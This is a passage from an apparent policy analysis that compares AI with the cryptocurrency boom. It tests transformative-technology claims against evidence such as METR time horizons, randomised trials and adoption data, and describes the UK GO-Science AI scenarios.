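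Accenture also questioned the purpose of the system's consensus layer, the part that gets separate computers to agree on the ledger. A blockchain is useful when nobody trusts a single party to keep the records, but ASX already kept them, and everyone who used CHESS relied on it to do so. ASX could easily have asked about the layer's purpose in 2016, before it committed to the technology.

The ASX project had problems besides blockchain. Two analysts, Bird and Klein, told the Parliament of Australia's inquiry that the way ASX conceived and managed the project was to blame, and earlier reviews had found that ASX's boards and committees shared too little information about risk. Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* reports that Deutsche Börse and the Swiss SIX Digital Exchange have made the technology work, though in less complex systems than the one ASX attempted.

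### What remains in 2026

Cryptocurrency survived a steep fall in value. *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (Berkowitz, 2026) put the value of all cryptocurrencies at $1.718 trillion on the morning of 5 December, nearly $2.7 trillion, or roughly 60 per cent, below the peak of autumn 2025. Trading was still heavy a day later, with $137 billion changing hands in 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026).

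Stablecoins are the cryptocurrencies that most resemble ordinary money. Their issuers promise to keep each token's value fixed, nearly always at one US dollar. In *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, valued stablecoins at about $320 billion at the end of May and estimated that people moved $28 trillion in them during 2025. That total is small beside the largest American wholesale payment systems, which settle as much in under three weeks, and many stablecoin transfers run between wallets with the same owner. BIS found that people use stablecoins mainly to trade other cryptocurrencies and, to a lesser extent, to hold dollars in countries with weak currencies. Stablecoins also account for a significant share of illicit activity on blockchains.

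The data firm Artemis and the consultancy McKinsey tried to separate stablecoin payments for real purposes, such as wages and money sent home, from other stablecoin transfers. AMBCrypto's *Stablecoin volumes surge to $35 trillion* gives their figure for 2025 as $390 billion, about 1 per cent of the $35 trillion they counted in all stablecoin transfers and about 0.02 per cent of payments worldwide.

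Some of the ideas behind cryptocurrency may be more useful without it, including to the central banks that Bitcoin's enthusiasts wanted to escape. Eight central banks and more than 40 financial firms have built a prototype, Project Agorá, that puts ordinary bank deposits on a shared ledger, so that all parts of a payment between currencies go through together or not at all. The BIS thinks this could make cross-border payments faster and less prone to error, though the prototype would need firmer rules and more resilience before anyone relied on it.

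A ministry could therefore describe crypto's record as a failure, a partial success or a large speculative market, depending on whether it looked at public services, stablecoins or prices. Prices are the least informative. Bitcoin's fall in December began after American security agencies told organisations to upgrade their encryption, on which cryptocurrencies depend, because of recent advances by AI companies. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports that the agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) lists other causes, including a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance, uncertainty about regulation and the prospect of tighter monetary policy. Many traders had borrowed to invest, and falling prices forced more than 500,000 of them to sell, but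 those sales were not evidence that anyone could break Bitcoin's security.

### Who makes the comparison and what they infer

Some people compare AI with crypto without expecting AI to disappoint. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that AI had brought "a whole attendant bunch of hype, and maybe some grifting", as crypto had. Sloan, who reported the remark, notes that both fields had taken in money very quickly. Hassabis complained that the hype "clouds the science and the research", and he wanted a more scientific approach to AGI because he thought it so significant. It suits the head of a large, established laboratory to distinguish serious research from opportunism, but that doesn't make the distinction wrong.

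Lipnickas, a marketing lecturer, goes further and calls AI a textbook hype cycle. *Artificial deja vu*, the version of the article published by DT Next, relies on a few companies as evidence. BuzzFeed's shares more than doubled after it announced that it would make quizzes with AI, but its business kept struggling. Klarna, a payments company, replaced 700 workers with a chatbot, then started rehiring after customer satisfaction fell. The technology news site CNET published AI-written articles full of errors. Lipnickas concludes that companies should use AI to help workers, not replace them.

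These cases show that some managers overreached, but not how common this was, because Lipnickas picked cases that had gone wrong and did not count the companies that automated a task and were content with the result. Lipnickas also writes that about 90 per cent of business blockchain projects had failed by mid-2019, but does not define failure. BuzzFeed is an imperfect match for Long Blockchain because it did use AI, even if the quizzes were disappointing, whereas Long Blockchain never had a working blockchain business.

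*Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a University of Michigan brief for public service organisations, gives similar advice based on the dot-com crash. It warns against adopting AI too soon and suggests asking vendors what evidence supports the claimed benefits, whether the organisation can test the product before committing to it, and whether a simpler tool would do the job.

This is sound advice on buying software, and ASX supports it better than the dot-com crash does. ASX did not ask the last of those questions, and the mistake cost it about A$250 million. Coyne also dismisses many companies' claims as resting on an "unfounded belief" that AGI is close, but the dot-com case does little to support that dismissal. A council may have saved money by putting off buying a website in 1999, but it would have planned badly for the next 20 years if it had also decided that the internet was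 a fad.

### The reply that AI is different

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) responds to the comparison in a 2025 Q&A for policymakers. It accepts that NFTs, virtual reality and the metaverse disappointed people, and that some AI companies are overvalued. But it argues that AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that are likely to make its effects larger and faster. The evidence is much stronger for some of these differences than for others, and some do not distinguish AI from crypto.

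CFG's first point is that AI produces cognitive work. Electricity powers a machine without deciding what it should do, and a calculator carries out a sum that somebody has already chosen. An AI system can produce an argument, a design or a program that nobody specified in advance. The point has held up well. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency, which has no AI product to sell, urged organisations to change their encryption and cited "recent discoveries" by leading AI companies. A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced findings about encryption. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange with strong reasons to play down the danger, had responded that the findings did not break Bitcoin, but conceded that AI could greatly shorten the years of study experts need before they trust a new encryption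 scheme.

As one of its examples, CFG cites a study by a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who reported that scientists using AI discovered 44 per cent more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the study's data. CFG's case does not depend on this finding, but a ministry should not repeat it.

The second claimed difference is that AI can speed up its own development, since AI companies can use their models to write code, generate training data and improve chips. The evidence available to CFG in early 2025 included Google's use of AI to help write more than a quarter of its code, and tests in which models beat researchers at tasks lasting under two hours. Leading models can now complete software tasks several times longer than they could then, so the mechanism is better supported.

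Using AI to develop AI is less unusual than CFG suggests, because engineers have long used machine tools to make machine tools and computers to design computers. The effect depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes on coding and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes three-quarters as long. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the project would still take half as long, unless AI also reduced the number of experiments or made them quicker. Doubling the speed of research would be a very large effect, but not the runaway process that "feedback loop" can bring to mind. Cryptocurrency has nothing comparable, because although rising prices attract more buyers, who push prices higher, this does not help anyone design a better blockchain.

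CFG's third point, that AI spreads over existing networks, is true but does not distinguish AI from crypto. Someone with a phone can start using a chatbot in minutes, without the new wiring that electricity needed, but can also open a cryptocurrency wallet on the same phone. NFTs and much of the metaverse were also online from the start. Existing networks let digital products spread quickly, including those that people drop a year later.

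AI and cryptocurrency differ in how people used them once they had access. Hundreds of millions of people use leading AI systems every week, whereas only about 1 per cent of the money moving through stablecoins pays for anything outside finance and trading. One figure counts people and the other is a share of money, so they can't be compared as a ratio, but they suggest that many more people have found an everyday use for AI. Even with existing networks, organisations have not adopted AI quickly. Most had still not deployed AI agents in 2026, probably because connecting an agent to systems such as payroll takes more work than opening a web page.

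CFG adds that one AI model can move between very different tasks, from legal drafting to making images. Walport's list of uses for blockchain was just as broad, running from passports to diamonds. But a government had to build a separate system to find out whether a ledger would improve its land registry, and most of those systems never got past a pilot. An official can check an AI model's range by trying it on a legal summary and a spreadsheet in the same afternoon.

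### Sorting the shared features from the rest

The features that AI shares with crypto mostly concern money and publicity, and the ones it doesn't share mostly concern use.

| Feature | Cryptocurrency | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Ledgers to transform tax, benefits and health care | Claims that AI will end work or cure cancer |
| Relabelling | Long Blockchain | Companies that advertise AI they barely use |
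| Fraud | Insider trading, theft and illicit payments | Voice cloning and automated phishing |
| Access | Through existing phones and computers | Through existing phones and computers |
| Measured performance | Few public projects with measured gains | Repeated tests against skilled people |
| Everyday use | Mostly trading | Hundreds of millions of weekly users |
| Paying customers | Largely people who hope to resell or trade | Businesses and individuals who buy a service |

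Fraud occurs with both cryptocurrency and AI, but it can be evidence either that a technology works or that there is no working product. Long Blockchain's investors lost out because there was no working product behind the name, whereas a criminal who uses AI to imitate a relative's voice succeeds because the technology works. Both kinds of fraud call for a response from the authorities.

Inexperienced investors are the hardest feature to compare. Goldfarb and Kirsch count them among the conditions that help a bubble form. Crypto clearly attracted them, and many had borrowed to invest. AI has attracted some too, judging by BuzzFeed's share price, but venture capital funds and very large technology companies have paid for much of the spending. These investors know more than first-time bitcoin buyers, but their mistakes can involve much more money.

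Paying customers count for more than investors as evidence that a product is useful, because they lose money if it is useless to them. The big AI companies already had billions of dollars in revenue when CFG wrote in 2025, though this doesn't show that they are worth their share prices. A ministry could accept everything in the right-hand column and still expect most AI start-ups to fail, just as most railway shareholders in the 1840s would have been right to expect their own investments to fail. The crypto comparison gives the ministry good reason to watch for misleading labels and reckless borrowing, but no reason to expect that the models will stop working.

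### How the comparison steers attention

An analogy also affects which problems officials notice. Those who compare AI to crypto will tend to think about fraud, misleading advertising and gullible buyers. Those who compare it to the internet will think about cables, skills and competition, and those who compare it to nuclear weapons will think about inspections and treaties. All of these may deserve attention, but a finance ministry that has just dealt with the victims of a crypto crash may assign its AI staff to investor protection and leave nobody to study how AI will affect the civil service.

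Some evidence suggests that hype affected what governments did about blockchain. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that advises governments, cites a 2020 survey in which 68 per cent of officials expected blockchain to be a strategic priority within two years. It attributes their growing enthusiasm more to rising crypto prices than to progress in adoption, since most pilots had achieved little. Officials may also have been responding to technical improvements or to what other governments were doing. A study of seven public projects, cited in *Global Adoption and Impact of Blockchain Technology in Government*, found that hype influenced adoption, as did support from senior managers and trust between the organisations involved.

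The evidence that the crypto comparison has changed AI policy is much weaker. CFG lists "why is this time different?" among common questions it collected partly from its dealings with policymakers, so some of them have probably encountered the comparison. Coyne gives public bodies sceptical advice without mentioning crypto, which suggests that officials could reach the same position without the comparison. Neither identifies a budget, law or programme that the comparison changed. To detect such an effect, a researcher would need the papers behind a decision, or an experiment in which similar officials received the same facts about AI with different historical comparisons and then chose what to fund.

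## How to test a claim that a technology will be transformative

An official can break a transformative claim into parts and check each one, rather than let a historical comparison settle the matter. Most such claims have four parts: the technology performs the task, people keep using it, its use creates more value than it costs, and the effects spread across the economy or change the balance of power. Each can fail while the others hold. The Australian exchange's new ledger never performed its task. Delaware's blockchain software existed, but the state never used it. Klarna's chatbot was in daily use but left customers unhappy.

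### Four claims in one

Splitting a claim into steps usually makes it look less certain. Suppose a promoter is 80 per cent sure that a technology will perform, 80 per cent sure that people will keep using it if it performs, and equally sure of each of the other two steps. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so the whole claim is more likely to be wrong than right even though each step is likely.

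| Claim | What to measure | What would refute it | How people game the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Success on new tasks from real work, compared with skilled people | Failure on tasks that the makers did not choose | Training on the test questions, or reporting the best of many attempts |
| Use | Share of intended users who still use it after a year, and for how much of their work | Use that drops when the novelty, subsidy or management order ends | Counting sign-ups, or people who tried it once |
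| Value | Results against a comparison group, minus all costs, including checking | Users who do no better than similar people without it | Counting hours saved but not errors, or selling below cost |
| Spread | Output, prices and wages in many industries, or what states can do to one another | Gains that stay in one industry | Quoting one industry's gain as everyone's |

A technology can create value while its investors lose money, as Britain's railway shareholders found in the 1840s, and a seller can profit from a product that leaves its buyers worse off. A finance ministry may care about the seller's profit for other reasons, but a claim that a technology will be transformative concerns its total value to everyone.

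A technology needs much less use to change the balance of power than to change the economy. For example, a defence ministry would have been wrong to wait for wide adoption of nuclear weapons before planning for them.

### What past forecasters got right

Forecasters have predicted what computers would be able to do better than almost anything else. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale, and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. About 45 of the 100 passed. The rate was about 80 per cent in computing and communications, and half or less in every other field. The judges gave high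 marks to satellite broadcasts direct to homes and the pervasive business use of computers, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright thought computing had been easier to forecast because its underlying technology improved along steady trends.

It is hard to say whether 45 per cent is a good score because, as Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same list. Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to judge, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, as Muehlhauser is inclined to believe, they were right about half as often as they expected.

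A larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), used a stricter rule. It took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead, and verified the outcomes of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so something forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 37 per cent of technology forecasts and 18 per cent of economic ones succeeded. Kahn and Wiener got 12 out of 32 right. If an invention arrived 15 years early, Albright's judges could have counted the forecast as a success when it failed under this rule, which may explain some of the difference.

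Mullins also found that forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 16 per cent. The gap partly reflects differences between two documents, so it is weak evidence that a ministry should stop consulting experts. Half of the successful trend forecasts came from one NASA report, and without it the rate drops to about 37 per cent. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964.

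In an earlier paper, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy of technology forecasts*, the same team (Fye and colleagues, 2013) also found quantitative methods more accurate overall, but experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the accuracy quite high, and much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects.

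AI is an information technology with steady trends behind it, so this record gives some support to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It gives much less support to forecasts of the economic consequences. Most of the hype that ministries hear is missing from these studies because it includes no dates, and researchers can't grade a forecast without one.

### How fast technologies spread

Adoption of a successful technology tends to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) describes 120 historical growth trajectories, covering centuries of technology, that Wagenvoort compiled for an Oxford doctoral thesis. One asymmetrical curve, in which the levelling off does not mirror the take-off, explained nearly 95 per cent of the variance across them.

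The thesis also shows why early forecasts of adoption are often too low. Analysts usually estimate the ceiling on adoption by fitting a curve to the first years of data, and the standard methods put it too low. The error can persist even when 30 per cent of the curve is visible. Energy forecasters have repeatedly underestimated renewables. Wagenvoort's forecast for solar power in 2050 has a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90 per cent interval runs from 13 to 470, so even a forecast that draws on 120 past cases leaves a 36-fold range. The method does not give high forecasts for every new technology, since its forecast for wind falls below many of the scenarios that climate scientists use.

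Wagenvoort kept only technologies with a complete S-curve and removed the years in which they declined. This excludes products that people dropped early, much as Gartner's later charts leave out failures. The curves can help a ministry estimate how fast AI agents will spread if they succeed, but fitting one to today's agents assumes that people will keep using them.

### Whether AI can do the work

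AI passes the performance test on a large and growing set of tasks. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, measured on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

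The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. METR estimates task length from the time people take, which varies from person to person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. Long tasks are also scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, but only to 31.

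This noise has already misled a careful forecaster. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model then scored about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November the best public model had reached 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in between and some of the agreement may be luck.

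The same multiple on METR's chart can also represent different gains in AI ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

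A benchmark can become less useful over time, as one for software has. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real faults from open-source programs and checks its repairs with automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct answers. Cognition's newer benchmark, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), grades changes on whether the person who maintains the program would accept them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent in November, the best in Anthropic's own comparison. This test is closer to what an employer wants to know, but Cognition, which wrote it, sells AI coding tools, and Anthropic, which reported the score, sells models.

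Agents look less capable in evidence from actual work than in METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) records how often agents finished research tasks from staff without further help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The same article says staff changed what they delegated over the period, so better choices by people could explain part of the rise. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

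These rates suggest that agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The gap is wider when users need more reliable results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's records with other people's extrapolations from METR's data, at an 80 per cent success rate. One extrapolation for the best models is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares matching models. Some delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But real employers also assign badly described tasks and pay for the attempts.

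Naam's evidence counts against the extrapolations more than against METR's measurements. METR showed that models can do long tasks when the instructions are clear and a computer can check the result. Extending that finding to ordinary work is an inference, and other evidence weakens it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

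### Whether people keep using it

AI has hundreds of millions of weekly users, enough to rule out a failure like the metaverse's, but that total does not show how much of their work they do with it. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who writes software with AI all day.

Survey results can vary widely depending on whom the researchers ask. CFG cites one survey from 2024 in which 65 per cent of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI, and another in which only about a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot. Both could be accurate, but a promoter will quote the first and a sceptic the second. Neither survey followed the same people for a year to see who stopped using the technology.

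The heaviest users of AI agents are probably the people who build the models. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The Rundown AI notes that running time measures activity and reveals little about quality. OpenAI's staff also know the tools unusually well and do not pay the list price themselves, so their usage is a poor guide to how an insurance office would use agents. Gartner's estimate that 17 per cent of organisations use agents is a better starting point for that.

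### Whether the value exceeds the cost

A tool can outperform people and still add little when people use it. In a study of medical diagnosis that CFG cites, doctors working alone got 74 per cent of cases right, doctors with AI got 76 per cent, and the AI alone got 90 per cent. Giving doctors the AI improved their accuracy by only two of the 16 percentage points available. A hospital that budgeted on the 90 per cent figure would have got less accuracy than it planned for unless it also changed who made the diagnosis.

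AI did better in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported full results from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. This is about as good as evidence of value gets, because the hospitals had built AI into an existing routine and the trial had a clear outcome and a comparison group.

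Three randomised trials of AI tutors seem to contradict one another. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that in 18 Tennessee middle schools, the online learning service Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

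The results conflict less when the four claims are considered separately. The pupils in Tennessee seldom opened the tutor, so that trial is mainly evidence about use. The university students had access and did worse, perhaps because some of them let the tutor do work they needed to practise, so that trial is evidence about value. In Sierra Leone, a teacher supervised the lessons. On this evidence, an education ministry could reasonably pay for supervised lessons, but not for a licence for every pupil to use the tutor alone. It should also want a second trial like the one in Sierra Leone, run by someone other than Google.

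METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either an older or a newer Claude model assigned at random. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match the older model group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot with only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it cannot show how much either one improves on working without AI.

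Customers' spending is broader evidence. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Some of that twelvefold rise may come from buyers who are experimenting or afraid of falling behind. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, spending about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can be converted into shares.

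Those accounts support the claim that customers value AI at today's prices. If Anthropic had to charge more to cover its costs, some customers would leave. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mainly on computing, which makes sense only if its revenue keeps growing very fast. Whether its shares are worth their price is a separate question.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

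The materials study that MIT later disowned had looked like the most impressive evidence on value in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, described a large American company that had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists, one randomly chosen group at a time. The paper reported a 44 per cent rise in new materials, 39 per cent more patent filings and 17 per cent more product innovation. It seemed to leave sceptics little to object to, because it described real work, random assignment and results that reached the market.

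MIT made its announcement in May 2025 after an internal review, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Citing student privacy, it did not say publicly what was wrong with the paper. By then, CFG's guide to AI hype had quoted all three of the paper's figures. The guide also used the materials result in a chart that had only three comparisons between AI and people. That result had no natural maximum, so CFG set the human level at 50 to fit it beside the others. A copy of the guide from August 2026 still contained the figures.

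CFG had no obvious way of knowing in early 2025 that the paper was unreliable, and well-known economists had praised it. But the guide was meant to help policymakers tell evidence from hype, and it used a single unreviewed study of an unnamed company as evidence. Officials can rarely audit data themselves, but they can ask whether anyone outside the study has seen the data and whether a second team has found the same thing. They can also keep a list of the figures their plans rely on, so that somebody notices when one is discredited.

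### Whether the effects have spread

AI has clearly affected software and AI research. There is much less evidence of a change across the whole economy, and economists' projections of it vary too widely to make up for this.

The effects are probably largest in AI companies' own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement partly on trust, a smaller version of the difficulty with the materials study.

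Anthropic has also reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Rundown AI points out that the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and that a person still supervised the work. A government wanting to use this number in a regulation would need someone else to do the rating.

Even a real doubling in the speed of AI research would be a gain in only one industry. To test whether the effects had spread, a statistician would check whether output per hour was growing faster in fields such as insurance, law and retail, and whether it had risen more in firms that adopted AI than in similar firms that did not. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that human and organisational change will determine how quickly these effects spread. Effects on security can come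 sooner; the American agencies' encryption warning of December 2026, for example, did not depend on how widely businesses were using AI agents.

### A worked example: office work by 2030

The claim that "AI will do most office work by 2030" is almost impossible to prove wrong, because a promoter could later count every email that AI had touched. A ministry could restate it as a prediction that, by the end of 2030, AI will do more than half of the work, measured in hours, that the country's office staff did in 2026, and that people will spend less time checking that work than they once spent doing it.

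Extrapolation supports the performance claim. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times METR's 27 hours, or a little over six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach year-long tasks in about September 2028; at seven months, which is closer to the pace before 2026, they would do so in mid-2030. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the common inference from that chart that AI will replace office workers in general. Much office work consists of short tasks, so reliability may matter more than length. If a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the job correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. The evidence so far makes the performance claim plausible for 2030 but does not establish it.

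Use is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that by 2030 AI can reliably do 80 per cent of office work, measured in hours, that organisations with 75 per cent of office staff use agents, and that they hand over 70 per cent of the work AI could do. All three would be remarkable, given that use starts at 17 per cent of organisations. AI would still do only 42 per cent of office work, the product of the three shares, and the claim that it will do half would be false. The shares have to average about 80 per cent for AI to reach half.

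To test value, the ministry can check whether handing a task to an agent would save money. It does if the chance of success times the cost of doing the task by hand is greater than the cost of the agent plus the cost of checking. For example, a four-hour task costs $200 by hand if the worker costs $50 an hour. If the agent costs $20 and checking takes an hour at the same rate, using the agent costs $70. At OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate, the expected saving in labour is $92, so the office gains $22 a task. At the 25 per cent rate for difficult coding it loses $20, and at the 79 per cent rate for monitoring it gains $88. These figures are correct only if the checker catches every mistake. Because the result varies so much by task, an office might sensibly automate some of its work and leave the rest alone for years, even if the agents are cheap.

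Even if the claim about "most office work" passes all these tests, it does not establish what would happen to office staff. They might do other useful work, lose their jobs, or produce more internal reports, and the national figures would differ in each case. A ministry that wants to plan for tax revenue or unemployment therefore needs a separate claim about hours and pay.

The claim that AI will do half of all office work by 2030 can be tested before then. More than 60 per cent of organisations told Gartner that they expected to have AI agents by about October 2028. If the share is nearer 30 per cent by then, or if agents still fail at a third of ordinary two-hour office tasks, AI is very unlikely to be doing half of all office work two years later.

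## How governments build and use scenarios

Ministries often have to sign contracts and set budgets before anyone can test the claims behind them. One way to cope with this is to use scenarios, each a coherent account of one plausible future. Officials test a plan against several scenarios to find out where it would fail, much as bank regulators check how a bank would fare in an imagined recession. GO-Science, which promotes the method across the British government, considers forecasting from past trends insufficient because it assumes that the world will stay broadly the same. This slightly undervalues trends, which have been a fairly good guide to what computers would be able to do. But forecasters have done much worse on economic effects, which are a large part of what a ministry has to plan for.

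### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

GO-Science built its first AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to have them ready for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method, to which more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed.

The team began with 27 uncertain factors, such as the supply of computing power and the public's mood. It grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": what AI can do, who controls and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. Every scenario assumed the developments that experts thought nearly certain, such as some further improvement in the leading models.

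Next the team described two extreme outcomes in 2030 for each uncertainty. For capability, the lower extreme was AI that works under human oversight and only responds to requests. The upper extreme was an early form of AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations, far too many to write up.

The team used morphological analysis to reduce the number of combinations of outcomes, by checking which outcomes could plausibly occur together. An invented example has only two uncertainties, the price of AI and how many firms use it.

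| | Most firms use AI | Few firms use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheap | Plausible | Plausible, if firms distrust it |
| AI is expensive | Implausible, since most could not afford it | Plausible |

Crossing out one box leaves three of the four futures. With five uncertainties, ruling out the same pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. Three such judgements can remove as many as 24. This makes the method quick, but it also makes mistakes more serious. If AI could be both costly and widely used, perhaps because governments subsidised it, the team would have wrongly discarded eight futures.

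GO-Science narrowed the combinations to 13 this way. Experts then voted for five that they found diverse and interesting, not for the five most likely, and the team wrote a full account of each.

At least one scenario, AI Disrupts the Workforce, still had a doubtful combination: automation upset the labour market although AI use scored only 3 out of 5. When GO-Science revised the scenarios in 2026, it raised that score to 5, reasoning that AI could displace workers on that scale only if a great many firms adopted it.

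GO-Science also had researchers test the scenarios with 32 members of the public, each of whom attended two workshops. They liked AI Disappoints best, the scenario in which progress is slow and investors lose interest. They saw wasted money as its main risk, and some were content to accept that. Thirty-two people are too few to represent a country, but their reaction gives officials a reason not to assume that slow progress would count as failure.

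### The 2026 scenarios

GO-Science published a new set of scenarios in June 2026, written with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty because the first set had mixed up how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
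|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Whether a high score is good depends on the category, since a 5 is welcome for security but alarming for job displacement. The scores are also fairly loose judgements. GO-Science, for example, gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex. A score of 1 does not mean zero, since AI in 2030 is still substantially better than it was in 2026 when capability scores 1, and people still use it widely when adoption scores 1.

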